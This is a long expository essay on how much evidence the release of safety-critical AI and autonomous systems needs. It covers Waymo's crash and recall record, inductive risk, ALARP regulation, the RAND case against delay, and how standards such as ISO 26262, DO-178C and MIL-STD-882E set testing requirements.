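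Much less is known about deaths. Waymo does not report them separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Its 271 million miles almost exactly match Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that figure assumes no deaths. With no deaths, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the US average of 1.20. With one death it would be 1.7, and with two it would be 2.3. The US average also includes country roads and freeways, so it is a poor match for city streets. The figures on serious injuries are encouraging, but they do not establish how often Waymo's cars are involved in deaths.

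### New software and new cities

Waymo changed its software and hardware many times over the 271 million miles, and its comparison combines the releases. Waymo argues that researchers do the same for other safety technology, such as automatic braking, and that splitting the miles would make each part too small to analyse. Combining them is a fair way to measure how much good the whole programme has done, but it does not show that the current software is safe.

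Suppose a company releases new software every six weeks and its fleet drives two million miles a week. Each version drives 12 million miles before the next replaces it. If there are no deaths in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 25 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 20 times the rate for human drivers.

Miles driven by earlier versions still count as evidence, because most of the software's behaviour stays the same, but they can justify only limited confidence in a new version. If one update in a hundred introduces a dangerous fault, nobody should be more than 99% confident that a new version is free of one before testing it, however far earlier versions drove. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. In their view, the only direct way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time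 without the repair causing a failure.

Moving to a new place has a similar effect, because a failure rate applies only to a system in a particular environment. Scanlon and colleagues report that early trials of driverless cars in San Francisco took place in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars spent more time in busy areas, and the human crash rate for the streets they used was over 30% above the county average. Adjusting the human crash rate for location keeps the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the system will handle conditions it has not met. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, for instance.

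In three of the cities, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries, which means it had none. The rule of three shows how differently those three zeros should be read:

| City | Waymo's miles | Upper limit on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |

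The data from Los Angeles are strong evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, and the data from Austin are barely sufficient. The Atlanta data are not sufficient, because human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have about a 15% chance of having none.

### What Waymo had to recall

While these averages improved, Waymo issued a series of recalls for particular failures. During a recall, the cars usually stay in service, and the company changes their software or restricts where they may drive.

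| Recall | What the cars could do |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | Drive past a stopped school bus |
| May 2026 | Slow down for a flooded lane but not stop |
| June 2026 | Enter a closed construction zone on a freeway |
| November 2026 | Enter closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | Fail to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals |

The flooding fault affected faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a car could detect a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, then slow down without stopping. NHTSA noted that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a temporary measure. This narrows the operational design domain but does not fix the fault.

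Waymo took the same approach to freeways. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It restricted freeway driving and, according to NHTSA, promised software to detect and avoid construction zones.

Waymo's cars were on freeways again by October. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the repeated entries into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, and the two November recalls covered all 4,488 of its cars.

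The school-bus failures also came back after a repair. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta passed a school bus while children were getting off. It reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done this before. The Robot Report noted that the school district in Austin had recorded 19 such violations, one while a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that an update would solve the problem.

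Waymo finished installing the recall software on 17 November 2025. Further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 led the NTSB to investigate. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars to determine whether the repair was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

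The incidents after the repair show that it did not remove the failure, but neither statement shows whether it helped. Suppose the old software passed 10 buses illegally in 10,000 encounters, and the new software 15 in 50,000. Most of the incidents would have come after the repair, even though the rate had fallen by 70%. To calculate the actual rates, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the repair, and it has not published even the total number of incidents. The absence of citations is weak evidence too, since schools close for the summer and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and reports it.

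### Why the average hides a repeated failure

Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Suppose they meet 100 stopped school buses in a million miles and illegally pass one in 1,000, and that one illegal pass in 100 injures a child. This would add 0.001 injury crashes per million miles. If human drivers illegally passed only one bus in 5,000, Waymo's cars would be five times as dangerous as human drivers around school buses and still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall.

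Most of the behaviour that prompted the recalls does not appear in the crash figures. The figures do not count a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone, and none of the eleven closed-lane incidents involved a crash. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, so it would not have counted a collision in one of those lanes.

Such failures recur because every car runs the same software. A human driver who misjudges a school bus is driving only one car and may be more careful after a fine, but a flaw in a fleet's software can appear wherever a car encounters the same situation, until someone repairs it. A good repair can also quickly make every car safer.

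### Testing a repair

After a repair, engineers run *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change worked and broke nothing else. For the school buses, they would first replay the recorded incidents in a simulator with the old software. If the old software does not fail there, the simulation has left out something that mattered, and the new software passing the same test would not show that the repair worked.

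The engineers also need to test variations of each incident, because a repair may fit only the recorded cases. The bus could stop on a hill or at dusk, its arm could be out while its lights are broken, or a child could come back for a forgotten bag after the others have crossed. They also need to check that the car doesn't stop unnecessarily. If it waits behind every parked bus, even when the bus's lights aren't flashing, it will block traffic and perhaps an ambulance. Finally, they rerun the tests for everything else the car does, since the repair may have changed how it behaves near fire engines or delivery vans.

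The rule of three gives the number of encounters needed. If the old software passed one bus in 1,000, the new software must handle 3,000 without a failure to show that it is better, and 30,000 to show that it is ten times better. If the fleet drives two million miles a week and encounters 100 buses per million miles, it would need 15 weeks to encounter 3,000 buses and almost three years to encounter 30,000. Testers could stage encounters with a real bus on a closed road much faster, but repeated runs past the same bus are not independent trials.

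A failed repair can show up much sooner. If a company claims that its software now always waits for school buses, a single illegal pass refutes the claim. The company can therefore decide before the release what it will do after the first one, such as keeping its cars away from school routes when the buses run.

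## Why should greater potential harm require stronger evidence?

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a failure rate with 95% confidence, but statistics alone can't determine whether 95% is the right level. A company might accept it for a machine that sorts parcels but require more for a drone that lands near children. This difference reflects what philosophers call *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim.

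### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example from factory quality control, people would want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also quotes a statistics textbook's remark that "there is nothing sacred" about the three customary significance levels, one of which is 5%.

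*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) examines the same choice in animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. A stricter standard of statistical significance reduces false alarms, and the needless regulation they lead to, but misses more real harm. Reducing both errors requires a better test, such as one with more animals, but a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

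Researchers make similar choices before anyone calculates a result. Douglas describes three evaluations of the same rat liver slides that produced different tumour counts. In the last one, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless may make the chemical being tested look safer than it is. Drone testers face the same problem if a rotor passes 40 centimetres from a dummy's head. Counting this as a success lowers the failure rate, and someone who reads only the final figure can't tell that the test was a close call.

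Some philosophers reply that scientists should leave the consequences of error to the people who use their results. In one version, scientists only report how probable a hypothesis is. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the claim that this is the probability, so scientists must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Douglas adds that the users never see the borderline judgements. Dressel reports that many specialists now reject the ideal of value-free science, and examines whether inductive risk refutes it. Safety testing can proceed without an answer, because someone must either release the system or hold it back. Testers can help that person by reporting borderline results separately.

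### A threshold for release

Douglas starts from four possible outcomes set out by the philosopher Carl Hempel. For a release decision they look like this:

| | The system is sound | The system is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release it | Benefit *B* | Harm *H* |
| Hold it back | No benefit | No harm |

If *p* is the probability of a fault, release does more good than harm on average when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

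The probability of a fault must be below 1 in 10 if the harm is 9 times the benefit, and below 1 in 1,000 if the harm is 999 times the benefit. The customary 5% threshold is right only when the harm is 19 times the benefit. Safety standards apply the same idea less directly, through tables that link the severity of an accident to the work the standards require.

Greater confidence in a system's safety takes less extra testing than one might expect. To show with 95% confidence that a drone strikes someone on fewer than one landing in 100,000, its maker needs about 300,000 landings in which it strikes no one. For 99.9% confidence, the maker needs about 690,000, a little more than twice as many. But people usually want worse accidents to be rarer too, and showing a failure rate ten times lower at the same confidence level takes ten times as many landings.

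The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses count. Suppose the harm is 999 times the benefit, but the company receives the whole benefit and would pay for only a tenth of the harm. By its own calculation, it could release the system with about a 1 in 100 chance of a fault instead of 1 in 1,000. This is a good reason for someone other than the company to set the threshold.

### What another month of testing is worth

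The formula only compares releasing now with never releasing, but a maker can usually test for another month. Suppose new automatic brakes would save ten lives a month, so each month of delay means ten more deaths. If a month of testing has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would kill 1,000 people, it saves 50 lives on average and is worth the delay. The delay is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1%, since at 0.5%, for example, testing would save only five lives on average.

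The chance of finding a fault depends on how likely the fault is and how good the test is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the brakes have the fault, and a month of testing would find it half the time. Each month that finds nothing makes the fault less likely:

| Month | Chance that the fault is there | Chance of finding it this month | Lives saved on average | Lives lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
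| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 26 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 14 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 7 | 10 |

The maker should stop this test after three clean months. A different test, perhaps in fog, could still be worth running because it might find faults that this one could never reveal.

These brakes would have passed the release threshold before the first month. Sound brakes would save 1,200 lives over ten years, so under the formula the probability of a fault can be as high as 1,200 ÷ 2,200, or 55%. Three more months of testing are still worthwhile, because they remove most of the remaining danger and little is lost by waiting.

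The result also depends on whether the maker can undo a mistake. If engineers would notice the fault after 20 deaths and could switch off the brakes' software that day, a 5% chance of finding it before release saves only one life on average. Delaying release would lose ten lives, so the calculation favours immediate release, but it treats the first 20 victims as a way of finding the fault.

### Risks to people who did not choose them

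Adding up lives saved and lost ignores who benefits and who is harmed. A customer who rides in a driverless car gets some benefit in return for the risk, while a pedestrian near a test vehicle may get none and probably never agreed to the test. Douglas points out that experimenting on people without their consent is wrong because of what it does to them, even if the results are accurate. People who join a drug trial sign a consent form and can leave, but Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a test car in Tempe, had no such choice.

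Requiring everyone's consent would rule out too much, however, including learner drivers, who don't ask pedestrians for permission. Society accepts learners partly because most people benefit from letting people learn to drive. That defence is weaker for a test fleet whose profits go to a distant company and whose service the neighbours can't afford.

An elected authority can give permission on the public's behalf, but that permission is a poor substitute for consent unless it comes with conditions. The company could test on closed tracks first, publish where its cars will drive, pay in full for any injuries, and agree in advance which events will end the trial. Residents should also get some of the benefit.

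Even a system that saves lives overall can treat some people unfairly. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines driverless cars that never kill their wealthy passengers but triple the risk to poorer people on foot. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and 7,522 of those who died in 2022 were pedestrians. If pedestrian deaths tripled and all others ended, total deaths would fall by more than 17,000 a year, to about 22,600, but about 15,000 more pedestrians would die.

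Koopman therefore wants several separate limits instead of one total. Driverless cars should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven ones, should not shift substantial risk onto any identifiable group, and should break road rules only for good reason. A fleet that fails to meet one limit can't make up for it by doing very well on another.

Much of Koopman's argument is about what the public will accept, and the public can be wrong. But the fairness objection does not depend on public opinion. A pedestrian can reasonably ask why her risk should triple so that someone else can travel more safely. Koopman acknowledges that separate limits also have a drawback, since a fleet that breaks one might still have saved lives overall.

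### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulation combines limits for each person with a weighing of costs and benefits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives these guidelines for one person's risk of death:

| Risk of death per year | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
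| Above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

For a single major industrial site, HSE also considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. It warns against applying any of these figures rigidly. In 2025 HSE was moving the framework to new web pages but did not intend to change its principles.

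The upper limits protect each person, no matter how much others would benefit. If a robotaxi fleet killed one pedestrian every ten years in a district of 50,000 people, the average risk would be 1 in 500,000 a year. But if half of the total risk fell on 100 people who walk past the depot gate every day, each of them would face a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the limit for the public. The company would have to make the gate safer even if its cars saved many lives elsewhere.

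HSE applied similar reasoning to domestic gas. The average risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because landlords who skipped simple safety checks were putting their tenants at greater risk.

Below the upper limits, cost is weighed against safety, but safety gets more weight. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an owner may omit a safety measure only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is clearly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not.

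Suppose a series of fog tests would cost a drone company £300,000 and prevent 0.1 deaths on average. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the benefit is about £100,000. The tests would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the British rule, the company must run them unless it can show that a cost three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE sets no fixed limit, but it allows a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the initial risk is larger.

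The rule is harder to apply to a new AI system than to a factory. HSE usually compares a company's precautions with established good practice, which may not exist for new technology. The risk is also hard to estimate, because even very long tests may not reveal how often a learned system fails.

A bias towards safety also makes more sense when extra safety costs money than when it delays something that saves lives. If testing delays brakes that would save ten lives a month, requiring it to continue until the deaths from delay grossly outnumber the deaths it prevents would increase the total number of deaths. HSE does tell its decision-makers to consider whether reducing one risk increases another.

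### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

The precautionary principle calls for action against a serious threat before there is firm proof of it. HSE requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. It sometimes gives more weight to how bad an accident would be than to how likely it is. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it accepts that a long and thorough search that finds nothing may count as some evidence.

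The release threshold leads to a similar conclusion when the harm is extreme. If a fault would do a billion times as much harm as a sound system does good, the chance of a fault must be below about one in a billion. Testing alone cannot show that complex software meets this threshold. The decision to release the system then depends on whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, and there may be no data to support either figure. Under a precautionary approach, whoever wants to release the system must first produce the evidence.

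Irreversible harm also removes the chance to learn from a mistake. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before they detonated the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. They could not have stopped such a reaction at the first sign of trouble, so any evidence had to come beforehand.

The usual complaint about precaution is that it relies on worst cases that may bear little resemblance to reality. HSE reports this complaint about safety limits, where critics say regulators end up overestimating the risks, alarming the public and spending too much for the safety they gain. HSE also warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse not to decide.

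Waiting can also do irreversible harm. An AI system that might detect a new epidemic early could fail badly, but without it an outbreak might spread unnoticed. A rule against every act that might end in catastrophe would forbid both using the system and withholding it. Precaution is more helpful when there is a credible way for the catastrophe to happen and waiting would do much less harm. Software that can launch weapons by itself could meet both conditions, although armed forces may reply that a rival will not wait. Robotaxis fit less well, because their accidents mostly happen one at a time and the operator can stop the fleet.

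### The case against waiting

The strongest argument against long testing of driverless cars comes from the research organisation RAND. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios for the United States:

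| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves about 22,000 lives a year on average over 50 years, while waiting saves about 19,000 a year over 30 years. Most of the difference in total lives saved therefore comes from starting 20 years sooner. People replace their cars slowly, so a late start delays the benefit for decades. Kalra and Groves also assume that cars improve faster when they drive more miles, because their software learns from new roads and weather.

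The result did not depend on these two scenarios. Across 500 scenarios, early release saved more lives than waiting in most cases over the short term and in every case over the long term. At best, waiting led to a similar number of deaths. That outcome required cars to improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

The argument is also a reply to the objection about consent. Pedestrians never agreed to face drunk or distracted drivers either, and keeping safer cars off the road leaves them exposed to those drivers. The victims of delay are also easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the people who would have lived if the cars had arrived earlier, whereas someone killed by a robotaxi is named in the news.

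RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the report, which was peer reviewed. Readers can easily check the central point without trusting the model. If a technology reduces deaths, more people die each year it is not in use.

### Replies to the case against waiting

A regulator can't easily tell when a self-driving car is 10% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's method would require over 40 billion miles of driving to show a 10% lower death rate. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to measure when a car had reached such a threshold. A regulator who relied on a rough estimate could approve a car that was more dangerous than human drivers.

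Safer cars can also cause more crashes in total if people drive more. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) gives the example of cars that are 20% safer but increase driving by 30%, which would raise crashes by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). For cars that are only 10% safer, an 11% increase in driving would cancel the benefit. If cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, as Waymo reports for its fleet, driving would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel it. The objection is therefore serious for the barely safer cars of the early-release policy but weak for much safer ones. RAND's model did allow for changes in how much people drive.

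Waymo's record also casts doubt on the assumption that cars need widespread use to improve quickly. Its fleet reached that 82% reduction within 271 million miles, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. If a few thousand cars are enough, a regulator can require a large safety margin without a 20-year delay. But the 82% figure covers injuries, not deaths. Waymo also drove those miles on public roads, so its record does not support keeping every car on a test track.

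Zipper also replies that governments can reduce deaths without waiting for driverless cars. They could require technology that stops drivers from speeding, or build narrower lanes and protected cycle paths. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and neither has robotaxis. Zipper accepts that a country can pursue these measures and driverless cars together. The measures reduce the number of lives that early release would save, but do not justify delay by themselves.

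Kalra herself warned that one crash could provoke a backlash that halts the industry and leads to the most deaths of all. Cruise quickly lost its permits and collapsed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, although regulators also accused the company of hiding what had happened. The Drive's *Waiting for Perfect Self-Driving Cars Will Cost Lives, Researchers Argue* reports that Kalra and Groves suggested a "middle ground" because a 10% margin might be too permissive given what people expect of machines.

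### What the arguments agree on and what divides them

None of these arguments implies that risk must be zero. Koopman would let a fleet operate once it met every limit, and HSE accepts that some accidents will happen even when a company has done everything the law requires. The case for early release also doesn't support selling cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. All sides can also accept a cheap test that is likely to find a deadly fault.

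Better data could settle some of the disagreement, such as how quickly small fleets improve and how much more people would drive, but not who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime. Someone worried about catastrophe will ask the maker to show that the system is safe, while someone worried about delay will ask the regulator to show that waiting saves lives.

People can also disagree when they know all the numbers. Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 20 of them pedestrians. A driverless fleet would cut the total to 70, but 30 of the dead would be pedestrians. Its maker can fix the problem in two months. If the city waits, about seven more people in cars will die and about two fewer pedestrians, a net loss of five lives. Someone who only adds up lives would release the fleet at once, while someone who thinks pedestrians should not be put at greater risk to make other people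 safer would wait and accept the five additional deaths.

The city may be able to avoid part of this choice by starting the fleet on motorways, where few people walk, and keeping it out of the centre until the repair has passed its tests.

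## How do safety standards turn potential harm into a required depth of testing?

Engineers usually look up the required work in a safety standard rather than weighing benefit against harm from scratch for each product. The main standards use different terms but follow much the same steps. Engineers classify the worst harm a failure could cause, then adjust for how often people face the danger and whether someone could step in. They then look up the required level of rigour in a table and do the work listed for it.

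### From harm to a level

The car industry's ISO 26262 shows these steps clearly. Engineers give each hazard three scores:

- **Severity**, from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 3 for injuries that people may not survive
- **Exposure**, from 1 for situations that cars hardly ever meet to 4 for common ones
- **Controllability**, from 1 if the driver or someone else can easily prevent the harm to 3 if they probably can't

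A table converts the scores into a level from A, the least strict, to D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reproduces the whole table, which is equivalent to adding the scores. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

Suppose a car's rear camera goes dark while it is reversing. The car could kill a child (severity 3), and cars reverse on most trips (exposure 4), but the driver can turn round and look (controllability 1). The total is 8, or level B, the level Lohn also gives camera failures. A driverless car has no driver to look, so the controllability score rises to 3 and the same camera needs level D.

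The four main standards compare as follows:

| | DO-178C | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Aircraft software | Safety electronics in any industry | Road vehicles | US defence systems |
| Levels, strictest first | A, B, C, D, E | 4, 3, 2, 1 | D, C, B, A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| What sets the level | Effect of a failure on the aircraft, its crew and passengers | How far the equipment must reduce the risk | Severity, exposure, controllability | Severity and the software's degree of control |
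| Hours per failure, roughly | A: 1 billion; B: 10 million; C: 100,000; D: 1,000; E: no target | 4: 100 million; 3: 10 million; 2: 1 million; 1: 100,000 | D: 100 million; C and B: 10 million; A: 1 million | No target for software |

The levels don't correspond across columns, so level B for a car is not equivalent to level B for an aircraft. IEC 61508 also has a scale for equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown system. Its limits range from one failure in 10 uses at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4.

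The hourly rates are targets for hardware or for a complete function. Engineers do not have to demonstrate them for the software alone, and mostly could not, because that would take too much failure-free operation. MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), calls finding the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best". For software, the level therefore sets how strictly people must work, on the assumption that stricter work leaves fewer dangerous faults. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Someone independent of the original work must check 30 of the level A objectives.

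### One image classifier, rated twice

Suppose a learned program labels vehicles in aerial pictures as missile launchers or other traffic. Its worst error is to label a bus as a launcher, after which people on the bus die. MIL-STD-882E puts any death in its top severity category, "catastrophic". A second scale, the software control category, runs from 1 for software that acts without any chance of intervention to 5 for software with no effect on safety. The two together give a criticality index, which sets the work:

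| | Advises an analyst who has time to check | Fires a weapon by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Software control category | 4 | 1 |
| Criticality index | 3 | 1 |
| What engineers must analyse | Requirements and architecture | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| What testers must do | In-depth safety testing | In-depth safety testing |

The advisory use belongs in category 4 because nothing happens unless the analyst acts. If the weapon instead fired after ten seconds unless someone cancelled, the program would move to category 2. For a catastrophic hazard, category 2 still gives index 1, so the chance to cancel doesn't reduce the required testing.

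The extra work for the autonomous weapon consists of analysing the design and code. That makes sense for hand-written software, but a neural network's code reveals little about what the network has learned. The testing requirement has the same wording in both columns, and the standard refers engineers to separate handbooks for more guidance. A team could therefore do all the extra work for index 1 without learning any more about how the program handles buses in fog.

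A project can continue without completing the required tasks, but an official must formally accept the resulting risk before the system endangers anyone. That risk counts as high at index 1 and medium at index 3.

The standard dates from 2012. A revision called Change 1 added the risk of harm to civilians in September 2023, according to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). The changes Hales lists do not alter the software tables. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that a working group then found 62 gaps in the standard and planned a new edition, 882F, subject to approval. The new edition had apparently not arrived by May 2026, when a U.S. Air Force safety supplement for one test centre, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cited Change 1.

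In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024) judged that current safety requirements were probably not adapted to AI. Mutuel's office, which certifies Army aircraft and missiles, had already begun revising its rules on severity, software control and level of rigour. It also recommended STPA, a hazard analysis method that covers accidents in which nothing breaks, though not as a complete solution.

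### What a human check is worth

*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes the control category as unique to MIL-STD-882E. Other standards credit human control differently. ISO 26262 does so through controllability, and Boeing's analysts rated a false activation of MCAS as only "major" because they expected pilots to correct it.

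It is reasonable to require somewhat less testing when an analyst reviews a system's output, because an analyst with an hour and a second set of pictures will catch errors that an autonomous weapon would act on. ISO 26262's guidance gives rough figures for drivers, rating controllability 1 if at least 99% could avoid the harm, 2 if at least 90% could, and 3 if fewer could. MIL-STD-882E has no comparable figure for how many errors an analyst would catch.

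Experiments suggest that people often miss a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

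A human check that stops 45.5% of errors would not lower the level of testing required on the car industry's scale. In IEC 61508, each step down in level permits ten times the failure rate, so a human check would have to stop nine errors in ten to compensate. Stopping 45.5% cuts the errors that get through by a factor of only 1.8. These figures can't be applied directly to military analysts, because the study used a simulated product that gave wrong advice in 12 of the last 40 cases. But they show that experience alone does not justify a large reduction in testing.

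In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. Nobody in the group without advice chose person C. In the group told that an AI had identified C, 35% did, and all of them confirmed they had trusted the AI.

Other studies found more resistance to AI advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants often doubted a robot's advice on a moral dilemma, and none described following it blindly. But someone who distrusts a computer's moral advice may still believe its label on a picture. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. It contrasts this with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which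 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice.

Because the results vary so much with the task and the people, a team that wants the discount should measure how often its own analysts catch the program's errors. Testers can slip wrong labels into an exercise and count how many the analysts catch at their normal workload. The nurses' answers show that asking analysts how much they trust the program is not enough. The exercise should also include hurried decisions. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a fighter pilot choosing from a rapid list of targets could overlook a civilian aircraft that the AI had wrongly tagged as a threat. Testers should also count the correct labels that analysts reject, since *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* points out that AI advice may save lives where the AI is better than people.

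Requiring less thorough testing for systems that only advise causes more trouble when the advice concerns a whole war. The top severity category starts at a single death, so a program that helps a government decide whether an attack has begun gets the same severity as one weapon, and then needs less thorough testing because it only advises. The British card *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended* suggests that such advice can be more dangerous than the weapon.

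Suppose one error by the weapon kills five people, and one false warning that a government believes kills 50,000. If both programs make errors equally often, the government's advisers must stop 9,999 of every 10,000 false warnings for the expected deaths to be equal. A government has more time and more sources than a weapon, but those sources may all rely on the same satellite. MIL-STD-882E lets projects alter its tables with formal approval, so a project could add severity categories for multiple deaths and reduce the required testing only for errors that people have been shown to catch.

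### Why covering the code says little about a neural network

DO-178C requires testers to measure how much of the code their tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A drone might be programmed to climb if it detects a person, or if its height sensor has failed and it was last below ten metres. These three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four well-chosen tests satisfy level A. Engineers also look for lines of code that no test reaches, because either a test is missing or the line has no purpose.

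A neural network runs on a fairly short program that multiplies and adds millions of learned numbers. The program runs the same statements for every picture, so one picture of an empty lawn can cover nearly all of them, and would do so even if the learned numbers were random. Testers can instead count how many of the network's internal units become active during testing. But a unit that is active in a clear picture counts as covered even if nobody has tested the network on foggy pictures.

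DO-178C also requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. In a machine-learning model, nobody can identify the learned parameters that fulfil a requirement such as "detect a crouching child". The National Academies add that it is unclear how anyone would write a precise specification for the presence of a car in an image. Without such a specification, testers have to rely on labelled examples.

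A more basic problem, according to Lohn, is that image classifiers make too many errors. In 2020, the best ones misclassified more than 1% of the images in a standard set of photographs. A classifier that handles ten images a second processes 36 million in 1,000 hours. To fail only once in that time, roughly the rate allowed at aviation's level D, it would have to be 99.999997% accurate.

This overstates the difficulty, because an error on a single image seldom causes an accident. A drone that descends for ten seconds gets a hundred pictures, and missing a person in one of them may not matter. But the errors are not independent, and a detector that misses a person in one picture because of fog may miss them in all hundred.

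Lohn also points out that a system can be more reliable than its parts. Under ISO 26262, two independent level B parts can together meet a level D requirement, and a level A part and an independent level B part can meet a level C requirement. A camera and a radar might count as independent, but the drone's detector and safety monitor would not, because the same fog makes both fail.

Another possibility is to license an AI system like a driver or pilot, with an exam, supervised hours and the threat of losing the licence. Lohn considers this promising but not imminent, because the existing procedures were designed for humans. A weakness in the program would also affect the whole fleet, although testers can examine one program far more thoroughly than they could examine every driver.

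### Standards written for learned systems

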